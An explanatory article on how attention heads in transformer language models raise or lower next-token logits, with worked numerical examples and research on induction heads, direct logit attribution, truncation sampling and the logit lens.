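# How attention narrows the candidates for the next token in transformer language models

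## What is narrowed when a language model picks its next token?

A language model is a computer program that computes, for a given text, how probable each possible next piece is. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation, attention, lets the computation at one place in a text use information from earlier places. For example, if a sentence begins with John and Mary going to the store and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", a trained transformer puts most of the probability on "Mary". The word "to" alone would not be enough for this prediction, because almost anything can follow it. Attention brings information about the names to the place where the model makes the prediction, and much research since 2021 has studied how.

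The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores are converted into probabilities. The candidates narrow when more of the probability is on fewer tokens. People often describe this as going from many possible tokens to fewer and then to one, which is roughly right, although the network itself never removes a token.

### One prediction from input to output

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the detailed research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It is tiny by present standards. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which describes a new training run of the same design, lists 12 transformer blocks, 12 attention heads per block, vectors of 768 numbers and 124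 million parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 blocks for gpt-oss-120b, with 64 heads per block, vectors of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

To make a prediction, the model first looks up each token of the text in the embedding, a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds another vector for the token's position. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this view of the transformer standard.

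Each transformer block writes to the residual stream twice, first through attention and then through a feed-forward layer, or MLP. In each attention head, the QK circuit compares the current position with itself and all earlier positions and gives each a weight. The OV circuit transforms the vectors at those positions, adds them up in proportion to the weights and writes the sum into the residual stream at the current position. The MLP uses only the current position's vector. It expands this vector into a larger one, passes each number through a non-linear function and projects the result back to the original size.

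After the last block, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. Layer normalisation, used in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and offset. Many newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square.

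The unembedding then turns the vector into scores. It is a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, and the score of a token, its logit, is the inner product of the final vector with that token's column. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes it as a match between a summary of the context and a representation of the token. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function makes them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

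$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last three steps as Softmax(LN($h_L$)$W_U$), where $h_L$ is the residual stream after the last layer, LN is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding.

The model produces a full set of logits at every position, but only those at the last position are used to pick the next token. Attention only runs backwards, so the last position is also the only one with access to the whole text (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*). The narrowing therefore shows up in the residual stream at that position, where attention heads bring in information from all the earlier positions.

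### Attention weights are not token probabilities

Each attention head uses softmax to turn comparison scores into weights over positions in the text. The network uses softmax again at the end to turn logits into probabilities over the vocabulary. The two uses are easy to confuse, particularly when the text already contains the likely answer, as it does with Mary.

The John and Mary sentence has 16 tokens, or 17 with the start marker that researchers often put in front. At the last position, each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has its own set of attention weights over those 17 positions, while the model's final output is a single distribution over 50,257 tokens. A head that puts 90 percent of its weight on "Mary" copies a transformed version of what was stored at that position. The copied material may raise the logit of "Mary", lower it, raise the logit of "her", or have no visible effect on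 names, so the 90 percent weight is not the probability that "Mary" comes next.

Attention can also make a token more likely when that token isn't in the text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, imagine a head that attends to the adjectives "scared" and "winged" while the model processes the last word of "A scared, winged creature". The information it adds from them makes the verbs "fly", "dart" or "shriek" likelier continuations and "stroll" or "debate" less likely, though none of these verbs is in the phrase.

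The probabilities over the vocabulary always sum to one, but in some recent models the attention weights over positions do not. Each head in gpt-oss has a learned extra term in the denominator of its softmax, so its weights can add up to much less than one. OpenAI explains that this allows a head to attend to no token.

How, then, do the attention weights shape the next-token probabilities? It helps to take attention away. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is reproduce which tokens tend to follow which: "Obama" after "Barack", for instance. After "to" it would give the same probabilities in every text ever written. Feed-forward layers would not change this, since they too work on one position at a time. So whatever difference John and Mary make to the prediction has to pass through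 some head's attention weights on the way. (This does not make attention responsible for everything that happens to the information afterwards.)

The route from a head to the logits is addition. Because the residual stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can rearrange the output as a sum too:

logits = embedding × $W_U$ + all head outputs × $W_U$ + all feed-forward outputs × $W_U$

Each head thus adds a number, possibly negative, to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The rearrangement is an approximation because it leaves out the final normalisation, which divides by the scale of the whole sum. Because of this division, a component that adds a large vector in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits will still shrink the gaps between them.

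### Four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits of 2 for "Mary", 2 for "John", 1 for "the" and 0 for "store". Exponentiating gives 7.39, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 18.50. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent.

If an attention head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "John", the logits become 5, 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, so "Mary" has a probability of about 96 percent. The table also shows the effect of each change alone. Its last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain.

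| Change to the logits | Mary | John | the | store | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2, 2, 1, 0) | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 1.69 |
| John −1 | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% | 1.68 |
| Mary +3 | 93% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.45 |
| Mary +3 and John −1 | 96% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| All four +10 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 1.69 |

In the second row, the probability of "Mary" rises from 40 to 53 percent even though its logit is unchanged. The probabilities must sum to one, so "Mary", "the" and "store" gain whatever probability "John" loses, in proportion to what they already had.

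Adding 10 to every logit, as in the last row of the table, leaves the probabilities unchanged because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. As Aboulalaâ puts it, logits are defined only up to a shift, so a single logit is not enough to tell whether a token was promoted or suppressed. Subtracting 1 from "John" has the same effect as adding 1 to the other three tokens. Whether a head "promotes Mary" or "suppresses John" therefore depends on the baseline, which is usually the average over the vocabulary. The second and third rows still differ, because raising "Mary" increases its probability relative to every other token, while lowering "John" leaves the ratio between "Mary" and "the" unchanged.

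Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtract the same vector from every token's row in the output matrix before compressing the matrix to 4-bit numbers. The predictions stay the same at full precision, but the rounding errors change, and a well-chosen shift reduced the distortion of one model's predictions by 93 percent. Models such as Gemma 4 apply another non-linear function to the logits before the softmax, so the shift has to be undone before that step.

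A real prediction looks much like the toy one, but with a longer tail of unlikely tokens. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* from TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of GPT-2-style models, runs GPT-2 small on the bottle-of-milk sentence. "Mary" comes first, with a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07 percent. "The" (4.67 percent), "John" (4.54) and "them" (4.11) follow, then "his", "her", "a", "their", "Jesus" and "him". The top ten have a combined probability of just under 90 percent. The other 50,247 tokens share the rest, and each has a probability above zero. No token is eliminated earlier, because the output layer scores the full vocabulary at every step, as Kadav and colleagues note. For GPT-2 small, this takes some 39 million multiplications per token.

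### Measures of narrowing

There are several ways to put a number on the narrowing, and each picks out something different.

- Entropy is $H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$. It describes the whole distribution and ignores which token is ahead.
- Rank is a token's place in the order of logits.
- Top-k membership is a yes-or-no version of rank: whether a token is among the k highest.
- Logit difference is the logit of one token minus that of a rival. It fixes the ratio of their probabilities, which is $e$ raised to the difference.

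In GPT-2's answer above, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 2.74, so "Mary" is about 15 times as probable. In the TransformerLens results for eight similar prompts, the difference ranges from 1.7 to 5.8 and averages about 3.5, which is a probability ratio of about 33. Each sentence appears twice, once with each name as the right answer, because the offset in GPT-2's final normalisation alone favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, whatever the text.

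These measures can disagree, sometimes to the point of moving in opposite directions. In the table, lowering "John" by 1 raises the logit difference between the names from 0 to 1 and puts "Mary" clearly in front, while the entropy barely changes. The disagreement is sharper if "John" starts at 5 and "Mary" at 2, with the other two tokens as before. "John" then has 93 percent of the probability, "Mary" has under 5 percent, and the entropy is 0.45 bits. A head that lowers "John" by 3 raises "Mary" to 40 percent and the entropy to 1.69 bits. The probability is now spread more evenly across the candidates, even though the correct answer, "Mary", has drawn level with "John". Both changes are real, so a study that reported only one measure would give a misleading picture of what the head did.

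Rank has a different weakness because it changes only when one token overtakes another. In GPT-2's list, "The" and "John" are 0.03 logits apart and "Mary" and "the" are 2.71 apart, yet each pair is one rank apart. Probability changes too much in the middle of its range and too little at the ends. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that swap internal activations between runs, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) calculate that an extra 2 logits can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the token started. They also plot the measures side by side for GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The correct token's rank jumps around layer 15, as its logit passes those of the last competing tokens, and stays the same at almost every other layer. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference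 appears as a large rise in probability.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters even more for suppression. If a head lowers the logit of "store" by 3 in the fourth row of the table, the probability of "store" falls from 0.6 percent to 0.03 percent, a change too small to see on most charts. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle multiple-choice questions, uses logits partly because answers that a component has demoted look like any other near-zero token after the softmax. It also uses probabilities, because they show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that measuring probability can miss components with a negative effect.

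Where the measures conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. It changes by a fixed amount when a component adds a fixed amount, and it leaves out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the model's general expectation of a name. But if damage to the network flattens all the probabilities, it lowers a strong wrong answer, and the logit difference rises as if the right answer had gained. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately. The measure also requires choosing the rival answers beforehand, though each can be a set of tokens. Kulumba and colleagues, for example, compare the average logit of a set of French tokens with that of a set of English ones.

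### Sampling, and the one real elimination

The network's forward pass produces a probability for every token. Separate software then chooses one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Most deployed systems instead adjust the probabilities, then draw a token at random in proportion to them.

One adjustment is temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 widen the gaps between logits, and values above 1 shrink them. Setting T to 2 lowers the probability of "Mary" in the toy example from 96 percent to 74 percent. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every token keeps a nonzero probability. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts the usual defaults between 0.6 and 1.0.

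The other adjustment is truncation, and this is where candidates really do go. The software sets the logits of the unwanted tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero, and the remaining tokens divide up the whole. The common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p, often 0.9 or 0.95.
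- Min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the leader's probability.
- Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest.

How many tokens top-p removes depends on how much the network has already narrowed the distribution. With p = 0.9, top-p removes only "store" from the starting distribution in the toy example. After the head has acted, "Mary" alone reaches the threshold, so top-p removes the other three tokens. Top-k with k = 3 keeps three tokens both times. The usual complaint against top-k is that the same k leaves implausible tokens in after "The capital of France is" and may remove good ones after "The story begins with" (Aboulalaâ's examples).

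Temperature can change which tokens a cutoff keeps. Applying T = 2 to the narrowed toy distribution before top-p at 0.9 keeps "Mary", "John" and "the", while applying top-p first keeps only "Mary". *Min-k Sampling* (2026) criticizes top-p and min-p for this sensitivity, because a higher temperature lets in noise from the tail along with the variety the user wanted. Top-k and top-nσ keep the same tokens at any temperature.

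Truncation removes implausible tokens before sampling because even a small chance of picking one adds up over a long answer. Aboulalaâ calculates that if these tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer is almost certain to include at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the model. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on school mathematics and on harder multiple-choice questions. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice test, mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer. Truncation recovered nearly all of this loss. For the models that kept their accuracy, no truncation rule clearly beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. Each test had only 50 questions, so a gain of up to 9 points can't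 be ruled out. But on these tasks, the forward pass in those models appears to have left so little probability on bad tokens that removing them made hardly any difference.

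## How does one attention head raise or lower a token's score?

A head's effect on a token's logit depends on how much weight the head gives each position in the text and on what it copies from that position. Short equations describe both, so we can calculate how much a single head adds to the logit for "Mary" or subtracts from the logit for "John".

### The equations of a head

Take position i, the last one in the text, where the model makes its prediction. Let $x_j$ be the vector that a head reads at position j, which is the residual stream there after the layer's own normalisation. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and each $x_j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The score of position j is the inner product of the query and that key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$. A softmax over positions turns the scores into weights:

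$$s_j = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_k}}$$

Two more matrices produce the output. $W_V$ shortens each $x_j$ to a value vector of $d_h$ numbers, and $W_O$ expands it back to the width of the residual stream. The head adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$o = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_j\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

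Elhage and colleagues multiply $W_O$ and $W_V$ into a single matrix, $W_{OV}$, because no nonlinear operation comes between them. This matrix is the head's OV circuit, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make up its QK circuit.

To get the head's effect on token v, take the inner product of its output with $u_v$, the token's column in the unembedding:

$$\Delta z_v = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_j \; u_v^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$$

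Each term multiplies the weight on a position by a number that measures how far the vector copied from that position points towards token v. The weight is never negative, so when the second number is negative, attending to that position lowers v's logit. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution and often do it for a whole head at once. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) instead separates the terms by position to show which part of the text each contribution came from.

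The final normalisation again makes this an approximation. Researchers usually take its scale from the actual run and treat it as a constant, so that the shares of all the components add up to the model's real logits. But the shares do not show what the logits would be without the head, since removing it would change the scale and the input to every later layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) drops the scale. This should hardly affect the ranking of heads within one prediction, but it makes the sizes of their shares harder to compare between predictions.

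### A copying head, with numbers

Suppose a head copies names. For each name it attends to, it adds 5 times the attention weight to that name's logit, and it leaves all other logits unchanged. If it puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", it adds 4 to the logit for "Mary" and 1 to the logit for "John". The logit difference grows by 3, so the odds of "Mary" against "John" grow by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. If the weights are swapped, the odds shift by the same factor towards "John". The table applies this head to the four-token vocabulary used earlier, with starting logits of 2 for each name, 1 for "the" and 0 for "store".

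| Weight on Mary / John | Added to Mary / John | Probability of Mary | Probability of John |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 4 / 1 | 94% | 5% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 1 / 4 | 5% | 94% |

The head's matrices are the same in all three rows, so its attention weights alone determine which name gets the higher score. A gap of only 1.4 between the two attention scores is enough to produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

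In the middle row, the head has nearly ruled out "the" and "store" without favouring either name. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes a trained model in this state. The model had one layer and one head, and its task was a bare version of the John and Mary problem with six possible names. It attended about equally to both names in the prompt and gave each a probability of about 50 percent, up from the 17 percent that a model with no layers gives every name. With a second head, the model solved the task perfectly. One head's output pointed mostly towards the sum of the two names and the other's towards the right name minus the wrong one, so adding the outputs roughly cancelled the wrong name. GPT-2 small also has copying heads of this kind, which researchers call name mover heads.

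If the constant were −5 instead of 5, the head would lower the score of whichever name it attended to, and some heads in real models do this. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes an example in a transformer that fills a grid with digits, as in Sudoku. One of its heads attends to the digits already placed in a group of neighbouring columns. If a column already has a 7, the head lowers the logit of 7 for every cell in that column and slightly raises it in the other columns of the group. If the column has no 7 yet, the head raises the logit of 7 there.

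### 64 numbers for 50,257 tokens

The toy head raised one name's score and left every other token's score unchanged. A real head generally can't do this. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but everything a head copies has to pass through a value vector of only 64 numbers. The head's effect on the 50,257 logits is therefore always a mixture of the same 64 patterns across the vocabulary ($W_{OV}$ has a rank of at most 64). These patterns are enough to tell many tokens apart approximately, which is why copying works, but not enough to set each logit independently. Tokens with similar unembedding vectors tend to rise and fall together. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, copying heads raised the attended token's score most and similar tokens' scores less.

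Many heads raise the scores of a whole category of tokens. Chughtai and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attended mainly to the words for the relation, here "country of", and raised the scores of many countries by similar amounts, whatever the subject was. Other heads attended mainly to the subject and raised tokens connected with it, such as "Italy" or "Rome". Both kinds of head raise "Italy", so it can get the highest total score even when no single head ranks it first. Mixed heads did both, which the researchers could detect only by separating each head's contributions by the position it attended to.

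The heads that read the subject also raise the scores of tokens that don't fit the prompt. For example, one of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Such wrong answers appear among the model's top candidates, and other components have to outweigh them.

The separation of the two circuits also limits what a head can do. For a given attention weight, what a head writes depends only on the position it attends to, not on the position it writes to. For example, a head that attends back to "keep" and raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues, who give this example, found many such errors in one-layer models. In a larger model, other heads and layers can at least partly correct them.

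### Three routes to the prediction

Direct logit attribution covers only one of the ways in which a head can influence the next token:

- The head can write to the logits directly, as in the examples so far.
- It can change where a later head attends, because later heads compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that includes its output.
- It can supply content that a later component transforms. Another head may copy the content onwards through its own OV matrix, or an MLP may turn it into something else.

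An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. In the small two-layer model they analyzed, K-composition mattered most and V-composition had little effect.

K-composition can be hard to spot, as an example from a commercial model shows. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for browsing attention heads and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head in the middle layers tends to attend from one item to another that doesn't belong with it. They tested this head on 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

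In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". It did so because an earlier head had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

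### Induction heads, step by step

The best-known case of two heads working together is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence the way it went before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the circuit promotes "sat". It works as follows:

1. At the first "sat", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream at "sat" that this token was "cat".
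2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query from the current token. The key at "sat" now contains "the token before this was cat", so query and key match, and most of the weight goes to "sat".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "sat", which raises its logit.

Without the first step, the query for "cat" could only match the earlier "cat", which is one position too early. The previous-token head is therefore essential, but direct logit attribution does not capture its role, because its output at "sat" affects the final prediction only by changing where the induction head attends.

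The circuit works even on meaningless text. When Elhage and colleagues ran their model on random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to an earlier copy of the token that would come next. If the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the model's computation.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying).

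If "cat" has appeared three times, followed twice by "sat" and once by "ran", a head that attends equally to the three matches adds twice as much to "sat" as to "ran". Older language models, called n-gram models, counted word sequences in a similar way. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the circuit approaches exact counting only as the attention scores become very large. With smaller scores, partly matching contexts also get some weight, much like the smoothing that n-gram models needed for sequences missing from their training text.

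It is less clear how much of a large model's behaviour depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads cause most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in predictions as a text goes on. Their evidence included more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a head's output to see what changed. The evidence was causal for small models without MLPs but mostly correlational for large models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) extended the ablations to widely used models. Removing the 1 to 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores showed that the models relied on them to learn from examples in a prompt.

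*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reported strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covered, with matching scores of 0.87 to 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. It also found that in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, removing the top induction head changed a measure of copying by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16. Copying therefore depends on the MLP as well as the induction circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex than the two-head version.

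### Loose matching, literal copying

Literal repetition can't explain everything that models pick up from a prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) points out that after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the answer "Cairo" isn't in the text to copy. Olsson and colleagues had already suggested that large models contain "fuzzy" induction heads, which need only a similar earlier context, not an identical one.

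Luger and colleagues found such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 and worked out what makes one of them fuzzy. At the end of a line of verse, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". There was no literal match, because "gleam" had not appeared before. They broke the attention score down into pairs of features to see what had matched. The main pair was a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the QK circuit was fuzzy. The OV circuit worked as in any induction head, promoting a line break because the head attended to one.

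Other heads in the same model matched words across languages, matched opposites, or matched family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Induction heads in the early layers more often copied literally, while the fuzzier ones were in the middle layers. The researchers analysed the poetry head in this detail on only one example, so its copying may not always be so literal.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two largely separate sets of attention heads that copy earlier text. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into several tokens, its token induction heads attend to the first piece, "window". Its concept induction heads attend to the last piece, "ane", where information about the whole word has collected. To find the concept heads, the researchers took each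 head's output on a prompt that contained the word, patched it into a run on a prompt that didn't, and measured the probability of the word's second token, which comes one step after the token the model is about to predict.

Ablating the two sets of heads impaired different abilities. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could still translate without the token heads, but failed to copy nonsense. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was given to copy. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b, the oldest model. These results suggest that token heads favour a particular string as the next token, while concept heads favour a meaning, which several tokens might begin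 to express.

### One head, three behaviours

An attention head can have more than one job, although names such as "induction head" suggest otherwise. Luger and colleagues found an example in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified the head as part of a mechanism for tracking line width, and it does attend from each line break to a previous one. But it also links the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the two parts of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed a separate cluster for each behaviour.

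The model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 into tokens in the same way, and the feature analysis suggested that the head would handle them all alike. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off, which neither the attention patterns nor the features had indicated.

An attention head can do several unrelated jobs because its output can point in many directions, which lets later components distinguish one behaviour from another. A single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Because a head's jobs can be unrelated, its effect on the candidates in one kind of text is weak evidence for its effect in another.

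### Why attention weights do not show which token gains

The weight $\alpha_j$ is only one of the two factors in the formula for $\Delta z_v$, so it does not determine on its own which tokens' scores rise. Many heads also put weight on an unimportant token, often the first, when nothing else matches. The value vectors there are small, so little information moves. Elhage et al. and Feucht et al. both correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. The corrected weight measures how much the head copies, but not which tokens' scores it raises.

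The vector at a position also represents more than the token there, because earlier layers have already mixed in information from other positions. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) illustrates this with the prediction of "time" after "Once upon a". Suppose the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then contributes 5 + 1 = 6 to the logit, which the current layer's attention weights would not show.

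Researchers were arguing about attention weights well before they had analyzed heads in this way. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights show which inputs matter for a prediction. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change in each input would change the output. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions.

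In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the rest of the model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a check of how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds. They could find the alternative weights, but these did poorly on a simple diagnostic that reused frozen weights from trained models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants to know which inputs matter should use methods designed for that, such as gradient-based ones.

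Much of this debate concerned recurrent networks, an older design, but the equation for a head helps explain why both sides were partly right. If $u_v^{\top} W_{OV} x_j$ is the same at two positions, moving weight from one to the other does not change the head's direct contribution to token v's score. With the Mary and John head, the same move reverses the answer. Gradients can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one position, its softmax barely responds to small changes. A gradient method may then assign little importance to the token that made the match possible.

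### Heads that retrieve a meaning

Gema and colleagues' method, LOCOS, uses the difference between reading and writing to look for heads that find a relevant fact in a long text when the answer requires understanding the fact, not just repeating its words. Earlier methods credited a head when the token it attended to was also the token the model produced. This works for literal copying, but the best head's average score fell from 0.97 on a literal task to 0.03 on one where the question used different words.

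In one illustration of LOCOS, the model has to answer "Yuki" from a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Head B puts a weight of only 0.08 on it but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". A method based on attention selects Head A, while LOCOS selects Head B. LOCOS calculates how much each head contributes to the answer's logit from the sentence with the fact, then subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's logit wherever they attend.

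They then disabled the top-ranked heads in six open models by replacing each head's query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the text at the current position. On Qwen3-8B, disabling 5 heads lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.321, and disabling 50 lowered it to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older token-matching method lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. Accuracy on arithmetic and on facts the model had learned in training stayed near its usual level, so the loss was specific to finding information in the text.

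Removing heads that raise the right answer's logit does not always make the answer worse. The researchers disabled the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which also contributed strongly to that logit, but mostly from irrelevant parts of the text. Disabling them had almost no effect.

Including the OV matrix made LOCOS more reliable across models, though attention weights alone can sometimes be the better guide. A version of LOCOS that used the same subtraction but only attention weights was clearly weaker on three of the six models and about equal on two. It was better on the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads cut the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method.

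The ranking also works better for groups of heads than for individual ones. On Qwen3-8B, only 2 of its top 10 heads were also in the top 10 found by patching heads one at a time, and on Gemma-3-12B only 3 were. Part of the disagreement may arise because LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer's score. If a head's output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, LOCOS gives the head a low score, even if the answer depends heavily on that head.

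## How can the candidates be read before the last layer?

Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to the output of one head. Researchers can also apply the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the network, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score at that depth. They can then follow the scores for "Mary" and "John" from layer to layer. Researchers call such methods lenses. The three main lenses differ in how they handle the layers that have not run yet.

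### The logit lens

The oldest is the logit lens, from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). It simply skips the remaining layers. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $u_v$ is token v's column in the unembedding, the token's score is

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

where LN is the final normalisation. After a softmax, the scores show what the model would predict if it stopped after layer $\ell$.

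The post tests this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using a passage about GPT-3. After "model with 175", the top token at an intermediate layer was "million". In later layers it became a comma, although the passage continues with "billion".

A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still do exactly the same computation, but the logit lens would then show nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its vectors this way. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

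Despite these reasons, the logit lens works poorly in some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the last token the model had read. The logit lens misses information about "Mary" if the model stores it in a direction that later layers have yet to convert.

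The lens can also be biased even when its output looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gave each token over a large sample of text, and compared this with the average of the model's real outputs. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the real outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore climb the ranking between two layers because of a constant that the later layers add in every text, and not because of anything in the prompt.

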